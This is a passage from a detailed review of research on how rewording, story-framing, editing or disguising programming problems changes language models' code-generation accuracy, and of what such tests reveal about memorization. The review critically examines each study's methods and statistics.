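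Roh and colleagues explain some of the gains by saying that extra constraints can make hidden assumptions explicit. They cite 11 cases in which Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the version with extra constraints but not the original. But the model failed only five of the original problems, so there can't have been 11 such problems.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 49 points when problems were rewritten as stories, while the other models' accuracy changed by at most seven. The drop remains hard to explain. Roh and colleagues suggest that the model relies on surface patterns in the original statements, and they noticed that its programs for rewritten problems were simpler and had fewer comments.

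One of their examples fits this account. A rewritten problem asks for the fewest one-point increases in task priority needed so that at least one of any three consecutive tasks reaches a threshold. The model restated this condition correctly, but its program raised every task to the threshold. For the priorities 2, 3, 0, 0, 2 and a threshold of 4, it answered 13 instead of 3. A fault in how the experiment ran this one model could also cause such a uniform collapse, and repeated runs on the original wording would help rule that out.

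### Whether the rewrites kept the meaning

Roh and colleagues describe the first five kinds of rewrite as preserving the logic of the task, but their scores support this only for stories and games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the rewrites on a scale where 8 or 9 means very minor, harmless changes, 6 or 7 means small logical shifts, and 4 or 5 means major ones. Extra constraints scored 3.82, below the range for major shifts and close to the range for a changed core task.

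An added constraint usually matters in programming. Suppose a rewriter adds to Same Differences that the array is strictly increasing. The n values must lie between 1 and n, so the only possible array is 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n. A program can then print n(n − 1)/2 without looking at the values. That program is correct for the rewritten problem but fails the original tests, which contain other arrays, so a model can be marked wrong because it read the rewritten problem carefully. Requiring the input to be a palindrome, one of Roh and colleagues' example constraints, can have the same effect.

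Using Llama 3.1 8B as the rewriter adds further doubt. It solved only 19 of the 100 original problems, yet to change the examples it had to invent new inputs and work out the correct outputs. A wrong output would make the problem statement contradict itself. The grader was also one of the models under test, and it rated the text without running any programs.

Still, broken rewrites can't explain all the lost points. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the original tests on 94 of the stories, 94 of the games, 85 of the problems with changed examples and 90 of those with extra constraints, so at least that many rewrites probably still contained enough information to solve the original problem. The remaining six stories are far too few to account for the 49 points that Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost. This argument is weaker if Gemini solved some of the problems from memory, which may have happened.

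The two negations change the answer, and Roh and colleagues treat them separately. Hard negation cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's published accuracy from 95.0% to 42.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 90.0% to 15.0%. But many of the tests still checked for the original answers. One problem is to count the passengers over 60, and its negated version is to count those 60 or younger. Three models counted the younger passengers, as instructed, and failed, while Qwen2.5-Coder still counted those over 60 and passed.

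The expected answers also differed between models. On one soft negation, Llama 3.1 8B's answer of 3 counted as correct, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer of 3 to the same input counted as wrong because its test expected 0. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that the tests were misaligned but still conclude that models struggle to reverse a goal, which the scores can't support. When AlphaCode's success on Cherry fell sharply under the opposite wording, Li and colleagues more plausibly took the drop as a sign that the model had followed the new instructions.

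Newer work screens rewrites more strictly. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), each rewritten programming problem must first pass checks that run code. A language model then grades it from 0 to 5 on four criteria. The rewrite must score at least 4 each for clarity and completeness, and at least 3 for how natural it sounds. It must also score 5 for asking exactly the same thing as the original, including the same limits and the same rule for ties, so a rewrite that adds a restriction on the input would fail.

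Screening matters most on hard problems. *RePro* (2026) examined automatic rewriting in mathematics, where a rewrite often needs a new reference answer. With two older methods, about 90% of those answers were correct for the easiest problems but only 75% to 80% for the hardest. An answer-preserving rewrite of a contest problem keeps its old tests, so this error can't occur. But if rewriters also garble hard statements more often, models will appear more sensitive to wording on hard problems than they are.

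### The smallest change that alters the program

*Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) measured how little rewording it takes to change the behavior of the program a model writes. An average drop shows only how often a model fails after a given kind of rewording. For each task, Paul, Zhu and Bayley replaced up to five words in the description with words of similar meaning, using a standard model of word similarity. They tested the reworded descriptions in order of distance from the original, closest first, and stopped when the model wrote a program that behaved differently from its program for the original wording.

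This gives two distances for each task. The smallest failing distance is that of the closest rewording that changes the program's behaviour, and the largest safe distance is that of the furthest rewording before it. The two can differ because there are only finitely many ways to swap words. If the rewordings lie at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and only the last changes the behaviour, the largest safe distance is 0.2 and the smallest failing distance is 0.4.

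The measure can distinguish models with the same average drop. One model might fail only on rewordings that replace five words, while another fails just as often when only one word is replaced. The second model is riskier for someone who phrases a task slightly differently from the benchmark.

Paul and colleagues tested four old models (Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 13B and Falcon 7B) on 900 Java tasks from textbooks and real projects. They conclude that changing two or three words is enough, on average, to make a model fail. This number depends on how they measured the distance between the original and reworded descriptions. With nine of their ten measures, the first failing description had 2.0 to 2.7 replaced words on average. The tenth measure counts changed words, so the search tries every one-word swap before any two-word swap. With that measure, the average was 1.1 to 1.4, so one swap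 was enough for most tasks.

Gemini Pro 1.0 was generally the most robust of the four models. All four were less robust on tasks whose reference solutions had more branches and loops, and on topics such as multithreading.

The results probably make the models look more fragile than they were. A "failure" is any change in the program's behaviour, including a change from wrong to right. Many of the swaps also damage the description. In one example, an instruction to replace a specified character in a text became one to replace a "specified protagonist". Paul and colleagues allow such swaps because people also choose words badly, but few people would make that mistake.

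The search also runs the original wording only once, so some failures may reflect chance rather than the rewording. It needed about 13 to 17 programs per task to find a failure. A model whose behaviour changed by chance in one program out of 14, whatever the wording, would produce a similar count. To rule this out, researchers could run the original wording as many times as the search runs rewordings, and count a rewording as a failure only if it fails repeatedly.

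The textbook tasks also average only 17 words, so one wrong word can remove much of the information. Statements in CodeContests have a median length of 1,628 characters and usually come with sample tests, so a model has more ways to recover from a badly chosen word.

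## Rewording meant to help the model

Some researchers reword problems to make them easier for a model to solve. A rewrite can help by making the statement clearer. It can also help by revealing part of the solution, as AlphaCode's simplified statements did. Only a gain from clearer wording shows that the original wording made the problem harder for the model.

### How StoryCoder turns a problem into a story

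In April 2026, Jang, Han and Yoo (2026), in *StoryCoder*, tested a method that turns each problem into a story before a model solves it:

1. A model chooses one of eight algorithm categories, such as graph algorithms or dynamic programming (building an answer from the answers to smaller subproblems). It also chooses a genre that suits the problem, such as fantasy adventure.
2. It writes a story in three parts, covering the task, the constraints and the sample tests.
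3. The same model or a different one writes a program from the story.

In one LeetCode problem, a robot crosses a grid, gains or loses coins in each cell, and may cancel the losses in up to two cells. The story version is set in 2342 and follows a mining robot that collects crystals and avoids hostile machines. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an incorrect program from the original statement and a correct one from the story.

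However, the story also calls the task "a classic dynamic programming puzzle", which the original statement does not. This hint follows from the instructions, which require the story writer to introduce the chosen algorithm and explain its logic as part of the setting. The published code, in gu-ni's *StoryCoder* repository, deletes the headings that name the category and genre before the solver sees the story, but leaves such hints in the text.

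### Results for 11 models

Jang and colleagues produced five stories per problem. The solver wrote one program from each story alone and one from each story followed by the original statement, ten in total. For comparison, it also wrote ten programs from the original statement alone. The score is pass@10.

The tests used 105 HumanEval tasks, 175 LiveCodeBench problems from early 2025, and 265 Codeforces problems rated 2000 or higher. The three closed models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku) wrote their own stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the stories for the eight open models, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives average pass@10 in percent.

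| Solvers | Prompt | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Original | 92.7 | 45.7 | 48.7 |
| Closed models | Stories | 94.9 | 50.7 | 56.4 |
| Open models | Original | 81.3 | 26.4 | 19.0 |
| Open models | Stories | 89.8 | 32.2 | 28.6 |

On the Codeforces problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 60.0% (159 problems) to 67.6% (179 problems). Scores rose in 31 of the 33 combinations of model and benchmark. Jang and colleagues report an average gain of 18.7% relative to the original scores. The average absolute gain is about seven percentage points.

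Small gains for a single model could be noise. Gemini scores 53.1% on the original LiveCodeBench statements in the main results but 49.7% in a later comparison. That 3.4-point difference is almost as large as the 4.0 points it gained from stories. The consistent direction across models is stronger evidence, although the eight open models all received the same stories, so their results are not independent.

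The main Codeforces set includes only statements of up to 1,000 characters. If a story helps by organizing scattered information, it should help more on longer statements. On 128 problems with longer statements, Gemini gained more than it did on the main set, rising from 35.9% to 53.9%. But the open models gained less, rising from 6.7% to 12.3% on average, or 5.6 points compared with 9.6 on the main set.

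Newer models gained much less. Given five attempts at each of 175 LiveCodeBench problems, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved one more problem with stories than without, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved three more and GPT-5.4 mini solved four more. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### Ten attempts from varied prompts

The stories may help partly by making the ten attempts more varied. Jang and colleagues generated programs at a temperature of 0.2, a low setting for the randomness of a model's output, so ten programs from the same statement will often share the same idea and the same mistake. Five different stories give the model five starting points.

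Variety helps only when a model gets several attempts. *StoryCoder*'s results fit this pattern, because stories did better than the original statements only above about four attempts. These results are therefore no evidence that a story improves a model's first answer.

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example in which the better of two models depends on the number of attempts. One model solves three problems with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and the other solves them with probabilities of 5%, 10% and 25%. The first has the higher pass@1, at 53% against 13%. With 20 attempts, the second leads by 84% to 67% because it has a real chance of solving every problem.

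With five attempts, the closed models solved 43.8% of the Codeforces problems from the original statement, 44.5% from stories alone and 45.9% from stories followed by the original. The gain was at most about two points, compared with almost eight when the ten attempts combined both kinds of story prompt. Much of the larger gain therefore came from variety, as the two kinds of prompt seem to succeed on different problems.

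The average for stories alone also combines very different results. Gemini gained 6.6 points and GPT-4.1 mini gained 7.6, but Claude 3.5 Haiku lost 12.2. The open models, which used Gemini's stories, gained about six points with either kind of prompt, so variety explains less of their improvement.

*Same Task, Different Statement* also found that trying many wordings helped more than choosing one. It tested rewrites that split a problem into steps, recast it as another kind of task or removed surface detail. GPT-4o-mini solved 76.0% of a mixed set of mathematics, logic and code problems with at least one of the original or rewritten statements, compared with 54.8% in six attempts at the original. But when a rule chose one version in advance, average accuracy across eight models rose by only 2.0 points on new problems, and hardly at all on code.

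A control for variety would change the prompt in irrelevant ways. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) includes such a control, which uses a random passage of poetry. *StoryCoder* has no such control, but it includes plain paraphrases.

### Paraphrases and stronger writers

The next table gives the eight open models' average pass@10 with different kinds of rewrite. Its Codeforces scores are about a point lower than those above for the same conditions, probably because it covers a slightly different set of problems.

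| Prompt | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original statement | 81.3 | 26.4 | 18.0 |
| Paraphrases | 83.8 | 27.2 | 19.3 |
| Five paraphrases in one prompt | 84.8 | 27.6 | 21.0 |
| Story of Thought | 88.6 | 29.9 | 26.0 |
| StoryCoder, Gemini 2.5 Flash as writer | 89.8 | 32.2 | 27.4 |
| The same, without choosing an algorithm or genre | 91.9 | 30.7 | 26.9 |
| StoryCoder, GPT-4.1 mini as writer | 83.5 | 28.6 | 21.7 |
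| StoryCoder, Claude 3.5 Haiku as writer | 87.9 | 28.9 | 22.6 |
| StoryCoder, Gemma 2 27B as writer | 87.8 | 28.9 | 22.8 |

Paraphrases added at most 2.5 points, so different wording alone does not explain the open models' gains. They are an imperfect control for variety, though, because they usually keep the original approach, whereas five stories can each suggest a different one. On Codeforces, Gemini scored 50.5% with paraphrases, well below its 60.0% with the original statements. The paraphrases may have lost information, or the two scores may cover different problems, since no whole number of problems out of 265 gives 50.5%.

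Story of Thought, an older method designed for multiple-choice questions, achieved most of StoryCoder's gain on Codeforces. StoryCoder's three-part format for programming problems therefore seems to add little there.

The choice of writer matters more. When Gemma 2 27B, an open model, wrote the stories, the gain was 2.5 points on LiveCodeBench and 4.8 on Codeforces, about half the gain from Gemini's stories. Gemini also solves far more of these problems than Gemma. This suggests that the stories help a weaker solver partly by passing on the writer's understanding of the problem. In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), experts' explanations of the algorithm likewise helped models far more than the models' own explanations did.

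Two other open models wrote stories, but their scores are harder to compare. Jang and colleagues discarded stories that were too short, repetitive or incomplete, and left out problems with too few valid stories. The LiveCodeBench scores for Qwen2.5 32B's stories cover only 119 of the 175 problems in the baseline. If the missing problems were unusually easy or hard, the comparison is biased.

Gemma also improved when it used stories it had written itself, rising from 22.4% to 27.1% on Codeforces, so the gains cannot come only from having a stronger model write the stories. Writing a story gives the solver an extra step in which to think about the problem, but asking for step-by-step reasoning instead brought no consistent gain.

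Naming the algorithm category seems to matter little. When Jang and colleagues removed that step along with the choice of genre, the open models' scores rose slightly on HumanEval and fell slightly on the other two benchmarks. The reworded problems could still hint at the solution, because a writer that recognizes it can describe how it works without naming it.

Another test is consistent with the stories containing hints. Jang and colleagues had Gemini identify the algorithm in each correct program. Programs written from stories matched the writer's chosen category more often than programs written from the original statements. They also attribute part of the gain to fewer wrong choices of algorithm, but they defined the right algorithm as the most common one among correct programs. A problem can have several good algorithms, so they may have counted some sound approaches as wrong.

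### Mixed-up stories and mismatched genres

Jang and colleagues broke the coherence of the stories by combining the task overview from one with the constraints from a second and the examples from a third. A model might read about a mining robot, then about limits on a wizard's spells. Gemini did worse on these mixed stories than on intact ones, but still better than on the original statements. Some of the gain must therefore come from something other than coherence, either what the parts contain or the variety they add.

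In a second test, the writer had to use one of 20 unsuitable genres, including a tax return, a divorce decree and a gravestone inscription. Models did worse with these versions than with stories in genres the writer had chosen itself. Jang and colleagues conclude that models reason best when the genre suits the problem.

The test supports the narrower conclusion that forcing a problem into a strange format can hurt performance. A gravestone inscription leaves little room for input limits and sample tests, so these rewrites may have been less complete or harder to understand. To isolate the effect of genre, researchers would need to check that both versions contain the same information and describe the algorithm equally clearly.

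### Nine prompt styles for GPT-5.5

A smaller change is to keep the task description factual but alter its style. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, Alarifi and Alam (2026) compared nine styles in October 2026, including a very short version, a formal specification, a checklist, a lesson for a beginner, a set of direct commands and a challenge to beat other AI systems.

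GPT-5.5 wrote one prompt in each style for each of five tasks, then produced nine programs from every prompt, for a total of 405. Three tasks came from the IOI, which gives partial credit. The other two measured speed on problems for which every known exact method becomes extremely slow as the input grows. One asks for the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, and the other asks for the most even split of a list of numbers into two groups.

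For the speed tasks, Alarifi and Alam ran each program on inputs of size 1, 2, 3 and so on until it took longer than one second. The score is

speed score = 100 × largest size solved / largest size solved by a baseline program,

where the baseline had ten seconds per input. It reached size 49 on the number-splitting task, so a program that reached 45 scored 91.8. Any wrong answer or crash reduced the score to zero.

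This score makes large differences in speed look small. For a standard exact method, each additional number multiplies the work by about 1.4, the square root of two. A program that reaches 45 numbers does about 2.8 times as much work in a second as one that reaches 42, but scores only six points more.

A single failure has a much larger effect on the mean. If eight runs score 88 and one scores zero, the mean is 78. On the number-splitting task, four styles had one zero each and means of 79 to 80, while the five styles without zeros had means of 85 to 88. The very short prompt had the best median, 91.8, but only the sixth-best mean because one of its nine programs failed.

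Alarifi and Alam used the Kruskal-Wallis test to check whether style had a consistent effect. The test ranks all 81 runs on a task and checks whether the styles' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Using ranks limits the influence of a few extreme scores. Because testing five tasks gives five chances of a false positive, they applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by five, the next by four and so on.

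| Task | Range of the nine means | Range of the nine medians | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner Challenge (IOI 2022) | 57.7–79.4 | 65.0–80.0 | 0.012 | 0.048 |
| Message (IOI 2024) | 29.0–36.3 | 29.3–31.4 | 0.029 | 0.086 |
| Migrations (IOI 2025) | 18.7–34.2 | 20.0–28.1 | 0.529 | 1 |
| Largest connected group (speed) | 56.7–72.3 | 58.2–80.0 | 0.968 | 1 |
| Number splitting (speed) | 78.7–87.5 | 85.7–91.8 | 0.008 | 0.039 |

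Differences between prompt styles remain significant on two tasks after the correction. On Prisoner Challenge, the competitive prompt had a median of 80, compared with 65 for every other style. The result on the other task, number splitting, is doubtful because the programs ran one style after another, in a fixed order, on a fanless laptop. Scores fell as the session went on, so the last two styles may have looked slow because the machine was hot.

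On the other speed task, chance mattered far more than style. Every style had at least one program that stopped at size 87 or below and at least one that reached 183 or more. On Migrations, the direct commands had the highest mean and median, but the test gave no evidence of a real effect.

No style did best throughout. The direct commands ranked second for average accuracy and last for average speed. However, the study had nine runs per style, so it could detect only fairly large effects.

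Even the Prisoner Challenge result may not be due to style. Each style had only one prompt per task, so a lucky phrase could explain the leading style's advantage. The prompts also differed in content. For the network task, two of the nine mentioned that the test networks were random, which a solver could exploit. Several independently written prompts per style would help separate the effect of the style from that of the particular prompt.

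### Why stories help in some studies and hurt in others

*StoryCoder* and *Chain-of-Code Collapse* seem to disagree about the effect of stories, but their setups differ in several ways. The table also includes *PECC* (Haller, Golde and Akbik, 2024), which compares story and plain versions of the same puzzles.

| Study | Writer of the stories | Solvers | Attempts | Change in score with stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
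| Roh and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Nine older models | 1 | At most 7 points for eight models, −49 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Jang and colleagues, closed models | The solver itself | Three models | 10 | +2 to +8 points on average |
| Jang and colleagues, open models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Eight models | 10 | +6 to +10 points on average |
| Haller and colleagues, mathematical puzzles | A language model | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | −2 points |

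Differences in the number of attempts explain much of the apparent conflict. With one attempt, the recalculated results from *Chain-of-Code Collapse* show no clear effect for eight of the nine models, and *StoryCoder* found no advantage for stories either.

The models that rewrote the problems also differed in ability and instructions. Llama 3.1 8B could not solve most of the problems it rewrote, so it could rarely have passed on a useful idea. It was told to add an engaging setting and leave the examples and constraints unchanged, while StoryCoder's rewriting models had to build the algorithm into the story. When Jang and colleagues tried Llama 3.1 8B in this role, only 36.7% of its stories met their requirements, compared with all of Gemini's.

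None of this explains why Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 49 points. Claude 3.5 Haiku also lost points on its own Codeforces stories, which suggests that some models handle story prompts poorly. But its loss was much smaller, and it gained when the original statement followed the story.

*PECC* shows that whether a problem has been rewritten can matter more than its style. Haller and colleagues took Advent of Code puzzles, which are written as stories, and Project Euler puzzles, which are short mathematical statements, and had a language model convert each set to the other style. GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on the original version of both sets. It solved 38.5% of the Advent of Code puzzles as stories and 28.3% in plain form. On Project Euler, it solved 7.2% in plain form and 5.3% as stories.

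Haller and colleagues conclude that stories help with one kind of problem and hurt with the other, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did better with the original wording for both kinds. The rewriter may have lost details, or the model may have recognized the originals, since they confirmed that its training data included the Advent of Code puzzles. On Advent of Code, Claude 3 Haiku did better with the plain versions when given one attempt and with the stories when given three.

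Stories can also change how a model approaches a task. In *The Imitation Game* (2026) by Zhang, Liao and colleagues, a Qwen3 model had to work out the answer to one specific input of a Codeforces problem instead of writing a program. It was right 23.8% of the time with the original statement, 34.4% with the background story removed and 42.2% with the task placed in a new everyday setting. It tried to write code in 38.7% of cases with the original statement and 0.7% with the new setting. Zhang and colleagues believe that the contest format prompts the model to recall familiar programs, which hinders reasoning through a single input but may help with writing a program.

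## Editing or disguising known problems to detect recall

A model that solves a published problem may have worked out the algorithm or reproduced a solution from its training data. Researchers can look for recall by changing a problem the model may know and checking whether the model's programs change correctly.

### Two tests with opposite predictions

An answer-changing edit is a small change to a statement that makes a different program correct. In the problem Same Differences, swapping two letters is enough:

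- Original: Count the pairs i < j for which aⱼ − aᵢ = j − i.
- Edited: Count the pairs i < j for which aⱼ − aᵢ = i − j.

Values now have to fall as positions rise, so a correct program counts equal values of aᵢ + i instead of aᵢ − i. For the array 1, 2, 3, the answer changes from 3 to 0. If a model's program still prints 3, the model has probably recalled the old problem instead of following the new statement. AlphaCode did well on a test of this kind. After "largest" was changed to "smallest" in the problem Cherry, it almost entirely stopped writing the original program.

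Disguising a problem means rewriting it with a new setting but the same answer, as in the version of Same Differences about a row of plants. A model that understands the problem should do equally well on both versions, so one that does worse on the disguised version may have relied on recognizing the original. Researchers can also change the input format. *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* poses 24 graph problems in up to four formats, because a model that can write Dijkstra's algorithm for a list of connections may fail when the same graph is given as a table.

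A drop in success can have causes other than recall. The new text may be harder to understand, the rewriter may have made a mistake, or the model may have failed by chance, since its results sometimes differ between two attempts at the same statement. A steady score doesn't rule out recall either, because a model may recognize Same Differences in the version about plants and reproduce a memorized solution.

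### *Small Edits, Big Consequences*

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, took 50 LeetCode problems and removed the examples and input limits. They then changed each problem in up to ten cumulative steps, using three methods:

- Deletion removed a tenth of the words at each step.
- Jargon replaced one ordinary word at each step with an obscure technical term.
- Flips changed one word at each step to alter the task, for example "max" to "min".

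Claude Sonnet 4 chose the words for the second and third methods. Each version appeared once with the original function name and once with the neutral name "solved". GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were run on all the tests. Three reasoning models (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking) were run only on the jargon and flip tests with the neutral name. Newer models have since superseded all six.

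Ismailov and Asanova ran the 11,853 resulting programs on the original tests, so a pass means the model solved the original problem, even if the new statement described a different one.

| Change to the statement | Solved the original problem, function name kept | Solved the original problem, name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Flips | 46% | 34% |

The result for flips is the most relevant to recall. Ismailov and Asanova conclude that only 54% of the programs adapted to the change, since the other 46% still passed the old tests. The true share may be lower, because a program that fails the old tests may simply be wrong, and the models failed 8% to 15% of the problems before any edit. It may also be higher, because some programs that passed the old tests may have solved the new problem correctly. Ismailov and Asanova wrote no new tests or reference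 solutions and acknowledge that an edited problem may still fit the old tests. The 46% is an average over one to ten flips. By the tenth flip, most of the non-reasoning models solved the original problem less than 30% of the time.

Solving the original problem after deletions is not necessarily a fault. The models had to return code and couldn't ask what was missing, so the best they could do was guess the most likely task. Ismailov and Asanova say 90% of the text was gone by the end. But if each step removed a tenth of the remaining words, as their method describes, about 35% of the text remained.

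Results from tests that swap in jargon are also hard to interpret. One LeetCode problem asks for the number of segments in a string, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. When "characters" was replaced with "phonemes", every model still split the string at the spaces. Ismailov and Asanova treat this as a failure to adapt, but a string of text contains no phonemes, and a human programmer might well assume that the word was a mistake.

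Hiding the function name lowered the pass rate by 10 to 20 percentage points, so the models clearly used it as a clue. A visible name can also give the model conflicting instructions, as when the name refers to a maximum but the statement asks for a minimum. Even the versions with hidden names kept the class name "Solution" and the function's signature, which lists its inputs and their types. Ismailov and Asanova admit that these may have helped the models recognize the original problem.

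The reasoning models were no better at detecting changes. They kept the original solution four percentage points more often than the other models after jargon changes, and about equally often after flips.

### New tests for edited tasks

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, avoided the problem of outdated tests by editing the reference solution first. They changed one part of its logic, generated a new task description from the changed code, and ran the code on new tests. Four programmers compared each new task with the original and judged 91% of the edited tasks in MBPP+ and 79% in BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark, to be about as difficult as before. The rest were split almost evenly between harder and easier, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain a large average drop.

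Zhang and colleagues combine two measurements in one index:

index = similarity to the old solution × (1 − accuracy on edited tasks / accuracy on original tasks).

The similarity score ranges from 0 to 1 and is based on both the text and the structure of the code. If a model solves 80% of the original tasks and 60% of the edited ones, the second factor is 0.25. If the average similarity is 0.6, the index is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Multiplying the two factors is meant to distinguish reuse of the old solution from general failure, which should produce less similar programs.

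For Qwen2.5 models on MBPP+, the index fell from 0.072 at 0.5 billion parameters to zero at 32 billion, but it remained well above zero on BigCodeBench. The larger models' programs often resembled the old solutions at least as much as the smaller models' programs did, but were correct more often.

The similarity factor is less informative than it seems, because each edit changes only one part of the solution, so a correct new program also looks much like the old one. Zhang and colleagues say that a high index does not prove that a task was in the training data. Their tasks are single functions, not contest problems.

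### Disguised problems from earlier and later contests

In *Beyond Retrieval*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested whether disguising problems lowers performance more on older ones, which a model is more likely to have seen. They used 167 LiveCodeBench problems from September 2024 to January 2025 and 175 from January to April 2025. OpenAI's o1 changed the setting, names and phrasing of each problem, and people checked that the meaning had not changed. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each wrote one program per problem in each of five languages.

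| Model | Problems | Original wording | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Earlier | 42.6% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Later | 37.6% | 31.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Earlier | 34.7% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Later | 28.5% | 30.3% |

This two-by-two design helps separate recall from harm done by the rewriting. If the disguised statements were only harder to read, scores should fall by a similar amount on the earlier and later problems. Claude's change was about 14 percentage points worse on the earlier problems, which fits recall. For Gemini the difference was only about two points, so most of its drop could come from the rewriting.

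Xue and colleagues instead attribute Gemini's drop on later problems to training data that run up to its stated cutoff of January 2025. But the later contests continued until April. The dates don't fully explain Claude's results either. Anthropic gives January 2025 as the limit of Claude's reliable knowledge, but Claude's training data extend to July 2025 and could include both sets of problems.

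Recall also does not explain the results by language well. On the two sets, Gemini lost 13 and 14 points in Ruby but only four and one in C++. Published contest solutions are far more common in C++, so a model that relied on recalling them should have lost more there.

Some of the drop may come from the tests, as Xue and colleagues acknowledge that checking them during rewriting may have caught programs that had passed only because the original tests were weak. The prompt is another source of error because it required every program to end with a call to main(), which stops a C++ program from compiling. A failed C++ program printed in the paper ends with that call. Such failures may partly explain why both models' scores are so low, and they add noise to every comparison.

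### Pairs of easy and NP-complete problems

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, from October 2026, combines edits and disguises. Each of its 12 problem families has an easy version that a known algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A small edit makes the problem NP-complete, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for the edited version.

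One family of problems asks for a colouring of a graph in which connected points have different colours. A program can solve the two-colour version by alternating colours as it moves through the graph, but every known exact method for three colours can take exponentially long. A model that recalls a colouring program without noticing the number of colours will choose the wrong algorithm.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then disguised both versions in up to ten rounds, trying to make a panel of four coding models fail. Each rewrite had to keep the input format and limits, avoid naming the algorithm, and agree with the reference solution on every example. A model outside the panel also had to solve it, passing at least the basic tests. Three students with Codeforces ratings of 1200 to 1399 compared 480 rewrites with their originals. They found that 20 (4.2%) were unfaithful, and the researchers removed those.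 At that rate, the unchecked statements would contain about 70 more.

The benchmark has 2,114 rewritten statements. Twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote one Python program for each.

| Statements | Easy versions solved | NP-complete versions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before disguise | 86.0% | 61.4% |
| After the last round of disguise | 56.4% | 41.9% |
| All rewritten statements | 63.8% | 35.4% |

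Disguising the problems lowered accuracy by 29.6 percentage points on the easy versions and 19.5 on the NP-complete ones. One easy task asks for the largest group of intervals on a line that all overlap, or the largest in which none do. Accuracy on that task fell from 99.0% to 46.7%. The study concludes that models often recognize familiar problems instead of reasoning about their structure.

The drop probably overstates the role of recall. The rewriting process favoured statements on which the panel failed, including failures due to chance or unclear wording, and some of the 12 models are closely related to panel models. Many disguises also did more than remove familiar phrases. Some stated the input limits indirectly, so the solver had to derive them, and others added true but irrelevant constraints or made an easy problem look hard. A contestant who had never seen the original would probably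 also find these statements harder. The average score on NP-complete problems was higher after the last round of disguise than over all the rewrites, although the last versions should be the hardest. The two averages may weight the statements differently.

The gap between easy and NP-complete versions does not measure recall either, because the NP-complete versions are harder for any solver. Some three-colouring tests use graphs of up to about 1,200 points with a hidden valid colouring, which the study describes as infeasible to find by search. A model could recognize the problem as NP-complete, write a sensible program and still fail.

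The researchers also classified every failed test:

| Reason for failure | Easy versions | NP-complete versions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 46.6% | 33.2% |
| Time limit exceeded | 30.2% | 22.7% |
| Runtime error | 23.2% | 44.1% |

For the NP-complete problems, malformed or truncated code caused 46.5% of the runtime errors. About a fifth of all failed tests on these problems therefore came from programs that were not valid Python, and these failures are not evidence of a wrong algorithm. The figures also overweight such programs, because a program with a syntax error fails every test, while a nearly correct one may fail only one or two.

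Raising the time limit from one second to ten increased the share of NP-complete problems solved only from 28.5% to 31.9%. The study takes this as evidence that most failed programs were wrong or would not run. Fewer than a quarter of the failed tests exceeded the time limit, which is better evidence for that conclusion than the small gain. If each additional item doubles a program's work, ten times as long allows only about three more items, so a correct program could still be too slow at the longer limit.

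The clearest sign of recall would be a program that solves the other problem in the pair, such as a two-colour program for a three-colour task. The study has no separate category for this error.

### Predicting the output of edited programs

Reasoning models did much better when researchers edited code instead of problem statements. In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) made one small change to each human LeetCode solution in a set, such as replacing a + b with a − b or < with <=. They gave a model the program and an input and asked for the output, which tests reasoning about given code rather than writing code.

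To check directly for recall, Yang and colleagues counted a "reversion" whenever a model gave the original program's output for the edited program. The table covers 184 program-input pairs from before the models' training cutoffs.

| Model | Correct, original program | Correct, edited program | Reversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.3% | 95.8% | 3.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.9% | 95.8% | 2.0% |
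| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 77.9% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 46.8% | 24.0% | 29.8% |

The three reasoning models, at the top of the table, lost at most 3.5 percentage points. The two older models lost far more and often gave the old output.

Some reversions are ordinary mistakes that happen to match the old output. The rate of the opposite error, giving the edited program's output for the original, is a rough estimate of how often this happens. DeepSeek-Coder-33B made the opposite error 10.6% of the time, and its reversion rate was 19 points higher. On programs from after the training cutoffs, the gap was only three points, which suggests that the model had memorized some of the older programs. GPT-4o's gap fell from 11 points to five. Yang and colleagues think the remaining errors come from familiar coding patterns that also appear in new programs.

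These results are compatible with Ismailov and Asanova's finding that reasoning models adapt no better to edited statements. A model can trace a given program line by line, and every symbol has a definite meaning. With an edited statement, it must also decide whether a strange word is intentional and then find a new algorithm.

### Memorization advantage

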